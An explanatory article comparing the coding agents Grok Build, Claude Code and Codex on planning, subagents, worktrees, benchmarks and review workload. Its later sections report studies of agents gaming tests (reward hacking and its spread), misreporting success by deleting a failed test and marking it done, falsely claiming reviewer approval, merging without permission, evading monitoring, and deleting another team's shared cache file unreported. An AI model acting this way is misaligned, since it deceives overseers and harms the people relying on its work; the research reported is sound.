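Claude Code's documentation described worktree isolation by 13 May, the day before Grok Build launched, and the Codex app had managed worktrees since at least April. Some launch coverage presented the feature as something Grok Build's rivals lacked, but this was true only of Codex's terminal tool, which got its own worktree command almost four months later. Its users could already separate files in the same way with one git command. The coding tools add conveniences such as copying settings files, cleaning up and, in Claude Code, blocking edits to the wrong folder.

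A reviewer who compared only terminal tools and looked only at Codex could have made the mistake honestly, but reading Anthropic's documentation would have made it less likely.

Grok Build was not the first to offer planning either. Ronacher wrote about Claude Code's plan mode in 2025. Codex must have had one by 26 February 2026, because the notes for version 0.106.0, reproduced in GitClear's *Codex*, mention a way of asking the user questions that had previously worked only in Plan mode. These are the dates of the earliest evidence, so the features may be older.

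On 16 March, Willison (2026) called subagents "widely supported" and listed documentation for them in seven tools, including Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor. *Codex CLI in 2026* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had moved Codex's subagents from testing to general availability by the end of that month.

Codex also had a goal command first. A May copy of OpenAI's *Codex app commands* lists `/goal`, which sets a lasting objective for the agent, and recommends using `/plan` first to shape it. xAI introduced its own `/goal` on 22 June. The shared name makes it likely that xAI at least knew of the earlier command, though the two companies could have had the idea independently.

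OpenAI published the source code of Codex CLI on 16 April 2025, under the same Apache 2.0 licence that Grok Build later used, according to Vaughan, in *Codex CLI at One Year*. This allowed xAI to reuse parts of it. In Grok Build's repository, Willison found copies of twelve tools from other agents:

| Ported from | Tools |
|---|---|
| Codex | `apply_patch`, `grep_files`, `list_dir`, `read_dir` |
| OpenCode | `bash`, `edit`, `glob`, `grep`, `read`, `skill`, `todowrite`, `write` |

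xAI acknowledges the copying in a notices file, and Willison thought it complied with both projects' licences. Judging by their names, these tools read and change files, run commands, load skills and keep a to-do list. None of them starts a subagent, creates a worktree or holds back edits during planning, so the copying doesn't show that xAI took the design of those features from Codex or OpenCode. What it shows is that the basic tools of a coding agent have become fairly standard. xAI's three launch features followed an established pattern, and what was new was mostly in the details, such as comments on single lines of a plan and worktrees that include the user's unfinished edits.

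### Choosing between them

By late 2026, each tool had all three features. The table gives the most recent documented behaviour of each tool. For Grok Build, this is the behaviour of the original harness, not the one it adopted on 30 November.

| | Grok Build, November | Claude Code, July to September | Codex CLI, September to November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Script, npm or building from source | Script or package manager | Script or npm |
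| Block on edits while planning | Harness rejects edit tools | Plan subagent has no edit tools; main agent mainly had instructions in 2025 | Probably instructions; read-only sandbox optional |
| Subagent types | `general-purpose`, `explore`, `plan`, custom | General-purpose, Explore, Plan, custom | `default`, `worker`, `explorer`, custom |
| Subagents at once | Unpublished limit; 32 per workflow run | Not confirmed | User's setting, or a number Codex picks |
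| Levels of subagents | Adjustable, default unpublished | More than one | Apparently more than one |
| New worktree starts from | Current commit and unfinished edits | Main branch on the server | Not confirmed |
| Source code | Apache 2.0 | Closed | Apache 2.0 |

For someone who wants to leave an agent working unattended, the sandbox probably matters more than planning, subagents or worktrees. Codex runs commands in a sandbox on macOS, Linux and Windows. Grok Build's sandbox is off by default, and xAI doesn't name one for Windows, so Codex is safer for someone who forgets to change the settings. If several agents will edit the same repository, Claude Code's checks on leaving a worktree are a good reason to choose it, because the most likely accident is an ordinary edit or git command in the wrong folder, and the checks cover both.

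Grok Build has the clearest rule for planning because its harness rejects edits whatever the model does. Its review screen also suits people who like to correct a plan line by line. Codex's read-only profile is better for users who also want to stop shell commands from changing files, but they have to remember to turn it on.

Costs are more predictable when a tool delegates only on request. Codex used to work this way, but project instructions can now trigger delegation there too. Users on a tight allowance can turn subagents off in any of the three tools and enable them only for jobs that need them. In Claude Code, adding a rule that denies the `Agent` tool turns subagents off.

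The choice of models could matter more than all of this. Grok Build now offers its rivals' models as well as its own. Codex is built around OpenAI's models, but since version 0.169.0 users can add other providers from within the terminal. Claude Code suits people who are happy to use only Claude. An organization that needs to inspect the source code can rule out Claude Code and choose between the other two, though Grok Build's public code may lag behind the installed version.

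Trying a second tool is fairly easy. Codex and Grok Build both read AGENTS.md, and Grok Build can import Claude Code's settings and continue unfinished sessions from Claude Code or Codex. Permissions are worth rechecking after a switch, because a rule with the same name can allow different things in each tool. For example, a programmer used to Claude Code's blocked edits might give a Grok Build agent the same freedom in a worktree without realizing that Grok Build lacks those checks.

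## Do plan approval and parallel agents produce better code?

The most recent benchmark scores for Grok Build measure the model and the tool together, so they can't show whether Plan Mode, subagents or worktrees improve the code. Experiments with other agents are better evidence. In one, teams of agents did much better than a single agent on work that splits into independent parts, much worse when each step depended on the one before, and slightly worse on ordinary bug fixes.

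### Scores for the whole tool

The latest figures come from *Claude Code vs. Grok Build*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 27 November 2026. Three days later, the terminal tool moved to Cursor's harness. The index in the first row combines the three benchmarks below it.

| | Grok Build with Grok 4.7 | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index | 42 | 58 |
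| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 30 | 49 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 32 | 64 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 63 | 62 |
| Cost per task | $15.35 | $15.47 |
| Time per task | 36.6 minutes | 53.3 minutes |
| Turns per task | 174 | 95 |
| Tokens per task | 17.1 million | 9.75 million |

Grok Build roughly matched Claude Code on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which, judging by its name, consists of questions about code, but scored half as high on terminal tasks. It finished sooner despite using nearly twice as many turns and tokens. The equal cost is a little misleading, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored 53 at a lower effort setting that cost $2.89 per task. These costs are based on per-token prices, so subscribers would pay different amounts.

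Most of the 16-point gap probably comes from the models. Judging by the order of the list, the firm also ran two other models in both harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 39 in Claude Code and 35 in Grok Build, while GPT-6 Luna scored 22 and 25. Switching harnesses therefore changed each model's score by only three or four points, while switching from GPT-6 Luna to Grok 4.7 within Grok Build changed the score by 17. Two models are too few to rank the harnesses, but these results don't suggest that Grok Build's design makes a large difference on these tasks.

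The ranking also depends on the type of work. In Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, Kimi Code CLI with Kimi K3.1 Pro has an index of 49. It beat Grok Build on terminal tasks by 67 to 32 but lost on FrontierCode by 22 to 30. OpenCode with GLM-5.3 has an index of 40, just below Grok Build's.

In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok Build vs. Opencode* gave Grok Build a score of 64 with Grok 4.5. The drop from 64 to 42 doesn't measure any change in the tool, because the 64 came from an earlier version of the index, which included a benchmark called DeepSWE and an older version of Terminal-Bench.

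Around the launch, the software company Superconductor tried Grok Build on its own product. *Grok Build is surprisingly competitive on our Personal SWE-Bench* reports that it was fast but behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on quality. The company decided to include it when running several agents on the same tricky ticket. Unlike Grok Build's subagents, each of these agents attempts the whole task, and the programmer can keep the best attempt.

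None of these comparisons includes a run with subagents turned off. An automated benchmark also has no programmer to correct a plan, so it leaves out the step that is supposed to make Plan Mode useful.

### Where the 70.8% comes from

The 70.8% score on SWE-bench Verified that many launch articles gave Grok Build belongs to an older model, grok-code-fast-1. xAI reported it in *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025) on 28 August, more than eight months before Grok Build came out. xAI measured it with its "own internal harness" and warned in the same post that such benchmarks don't fully reflect real software engineering.

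Digital Applied compared the 70.8% with 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 88.7% for GPT-5.5. Codersera, a blog, listed it under "Grok 4.3 / grok-code-fast-1", as if both models had the same score. Codersera also warned that each company had used its own harness, which can change the result by several points, and that no neutral comparison of the three tools existed in mid-May.

The redirect from grok-code-fast-1 to grok-build-0.1 probably contributed to the mistake, since a writer looking up the launch model could easily have found the older model's score. The comparison may even have been unfair to Grok Build, since it compared a 2025 model with 2026 rivals.

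The benchmark also has problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent has to write a working fix for each. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations with the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Kilo, which makes a rival coding agent, reported that grok-build-0.1 completed 50.6% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Kilo's harness. The test didn't use Grok Build's tools, instructions or Plan Mode. The result isn't comparable with the 85% that Artificial Analysis recorded in August for Grok Build on a benchmark it calls Terminal-Bench v2, because both the model and the harness were different.

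### One agent or a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extra agents help by comparing single agents with teams on six benchmarks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams got the same tools, instructions and maximum amount of work, so a team couldn't score higher just by doing more.

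The researchers tried four ways of organizing a team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a lead agent divides the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, all the agents discuss the task with each other.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the others can also exchange some messages directly.

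Grok Build's parent agent and subagents most resemble the centralized team, or the hybrid team when subagents message each other. The table shows the average success rate for a single agent and for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | About 21% |
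| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | About 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

The often-quoted losses of 39 to 70% on sequential tasks come from the last row. They are relative, since 34.6% is 39% lower than 56.8% and 17.0% is 70% lower.

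PlanCraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, since looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its limited budget on messages about the other two jobs.

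PlanCraft's results are a reason for caution about splitting a sequential task. They don't apply to Plan Mode because PlanCraft, despite its name, doesn't test whether writing a plan first helps.

On financial analysis, by contrast, multiple agents did better than one because the parts of the task are separate. One agent could read news on regulation while a second went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A lead agent then combined their findings. This centralized team solved 80.8% more tasks than a single agent, again in relative terms. xAI's demonstration of six subagents searching for the cause of a slowdown has a similar structure, so it is the kind of job where subagents are most likely to help.

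The most relevant results for programming are those on SWE-bench Verified, where the differences are small. Kim and colleagues tested eight models on only 20 of its 500 tasks, so the gap between one agent and the best team is about two solved tasks in 160 attempts, which could easily be chance. The worst team, made up of independent agents, solved about 12 fewer. On Terminal-Bench, which also had 20 tasks, the centralized team came last, with about 11 fewer.

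Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves little for the others to improve, and coordinating them still adds overhead. If this holds for the much stronger models of late 2026, subagents are least useful on the routine fixes that one agent already handles well. They might still help on harder jobs. The 45% threshold is a rough guide, because it comes from a statistical model that explains only about 37% of the variation in new results. The model is better at predicting which arrangement of agents will work best, and did so correctly in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

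In the study, independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair but less like normal use. Someone who starts six subagents in Grok Build usually accepts that they may use more tokens in total, as the latency search calculation showed, in return for a faster answer. The experiment mainly measured success, not how long the user waited. It varied how agents communicated but not whether they shared a folder, so it can't show whether worktrees help.

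### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic's compiler experiment shows what parallel agents can achieve when money is less of a constraint. A compiler turns source code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes asking 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch.

The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, which cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and compiled the game Doom.

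There was no lead agent and no messaging. The agents divided the work through text files:

1. An agent claims a task by adding a file to a shared folder, for example `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents claim the same task, git's synchronization forces the second to choose another.
2. The agent does the work in its own clone.
3. It merges in the other agents' changes, sends the result to the shared repository and deletes the file.
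4. A new session starts in a fresh container and looks for the next task.

This stops two agents from doing the same task, but not from editing the same file for different tasks. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent and that Claude could resolve them, but doesn't count them or check how often a resolution broke another agent's work. Even a merge without a conflict can break that work, as it did with the shop's receipt.

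The system worked well while hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, because each agent could work on a different test. To get the agents past the kernel bug that had blocked them all, Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so the agents could work on different files.

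Few projects have this advantage. Developers can check a new C compiler against decades of existing tests and another trusted compiler, but a company that wants a new login system has neither. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and feedback for the agents, and warns that unless the tests are nearly perfect, "Claude will solve the wrong problem".

The compiler also had clear limits. It needed GCC's help for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Even with every optimization turned on, it produced slower code than GCC did with none. Towards the end, new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked, even after Carlini added stricter automatic checks. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) summarizes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed but concluded that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates coding.

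Carlini's experiment had no comparison group, such as one agent with the same $20,000 or four agents instead of 16, so it can't show how much of the result came from working in parallel. UT Austin teaches the experiment as proof of capability, not as a reason to make 16 agents the default. The experiment isn't evidence for plan approval either, because the agents chose their own tasks and ran with permission requests turned off.

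### Planning first, and keeping to the plan

The evidence for planning first is much weaker than the evidence for or against teams. xAI's 2025 post quotes a programmer who used grok-code-fast-1 in Cursor to build a battle simulator. The programmer planned large features before building them in phases, and found that this "works way better than dumping a huge prompt on it". This is one opinion, selected by xAI, and the improvement may have come from the smaller tasks rather than the plan.

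A proper test would give the same model the same tasks with and without an approved plan, and score the results with tests the agent hadn't seen. It would also record how long people spent reading the plans, since an extra prompt or a second attempt might be a better use of that time. Reliably detecting a useful gain, such as a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%, would take nearly 400 tasks in each group. Using the same tasks in both groups would reduce that number, but 20 tasks would still be far too few.

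Tech Jacks Solutions found no published data on whether agents follow approved plans. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers a closely related problem. Zhang, of the research group Transluce, looked at 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%, though some sessions may have had both problems.

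In one of Zhang's examples, an agent had a job with several phases, one of which was to convert a set of tests to a new system. It failed to convert one test, deleted it, and ticked "Integration Tests Converted" in its summary. Someone who compared that summary with the plan would have found every phase marked complete, but a diff would have shown the deleted test.

Other agents merged changes into a project's main branch without permission or claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it hadn't. Grok Build users therefore have reason to read the reviewer subagent's own transcript after a planned change instead of relying on the parent agent's account of the review.

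At a rate of 2%, a team that runs 100 sessions a week should expect about two with a seriously false report of success. People could stop checking at that rate, even though it is high enough to matter. The 2% doesn't measure how often agents depart from approved plans, because it leaves out honest mistakes, such as forgetting a step, which may well be more common.

### Cheating on tests

Agents can cheat on the tests they use to check their work. For example, if a test checks that a $50 order gets free delivery, an agent could pass it by writing code that waives the charge only for that exact order. Researchers call this reward hacking. It matters more with parallel agents because nobody watches all of them closely and they can learn from each other.

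Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed.

Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that had seen it cheated. The cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

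In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This may be a reason to keep agents apart. In Grok Build, a bad shortcut could spread through direct messages between subagents or through the commits that linked worktrees share. Vaid didn't test Grok Build, so this is only a plausible consequence. An easy precaution would be to repair any cheat in a new session instead of continuing the one that contains it.

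In December, the security company Gray Swan began publishing results from its own safety tests. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Only Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often, at 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The test counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent must free space in a build cache (a store of reusable files) that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

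Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes these as "ordinary tasks" and ranks 20 models on them. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic the items are. With so few scenarios, the percentages are uncertain (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), but not by enough to explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

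The 50.9% result applies to the model, not to Grok Build. A run in Grok Build also involves the tool's standing instructions to keep tests honest, and any permission rules, hooks and sandbox the user has set up. In ask mode, the user could normally have refused the command that deleted the cache file. Grok Build can also run other companies' models. The result therefore doesn't show that half of all Grok Build sessions involve cheating, but running Grok 4.7 unattended in always-approve mode removes most of what might make the tool safer than the model.

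### Whether people can keep up

Plan approval and parallel agents depend on a person who reads plans, diffs and test results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to that person's workload, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, with no limit on tokens.

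The company reached its goal after ten months. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Not all of this increase came from AI tools. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and accounted for general trends using developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that adopting AI increased output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so this figure may partly reflect differences between heavy users and other developers.

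The increase doesn't seem to come from developers splitting the same work into smaller pull requests to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, but the rise in older projects was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

The reviewers paid for it. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. This is how the reviews changed:

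| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, however many arrived, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review and approved the rest without looking closely. The same could happen on Grok Build's plan screen, where approval takes one keypress, if a programmer has to approve ten plans in a morning instead of one. This is an analogy, because the study by He and colleagues didn't cover plan approval.

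Less review didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers only undo a change if they notice a problem and decide to reverse it. The study couldn't measure failures in the running product or whether the code had become harder to maintain.

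*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. The review rate for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were common, so part of the gap reflects differences between these people and other contributors rather than the effects of their agents.

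AI tools also increase the amount of code more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on over 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, this produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

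The gains shrink at each step from writing code to people using the software. IT Brew journalist Kim reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases for agents that edit alongside the developer. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

Their explanation is that human work has become the bottleneck. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that each is of little use without more of the other. A standard formula shows the effect. If AI work (A) and human work (H) start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

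finished software = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The equal weights are an assumption for this example and don't come from the study.

| AI work | Human work | Finished software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.48 |

Going from two agents' worth of work to three adds almost nothing here, but giving people 20% more capacity to specify, check and release the work doubles the gain, from 24% to 48%. Subagents and worktrees mainly increase the amount of agent work (the first column). Plan approval could increase people's capacity (the second column) if reading a short plan saves a reviewer from untangling a large diff that took the wrong approach. It could also reduce that capacity if the programmer has to read the plan and still check the whole diff.
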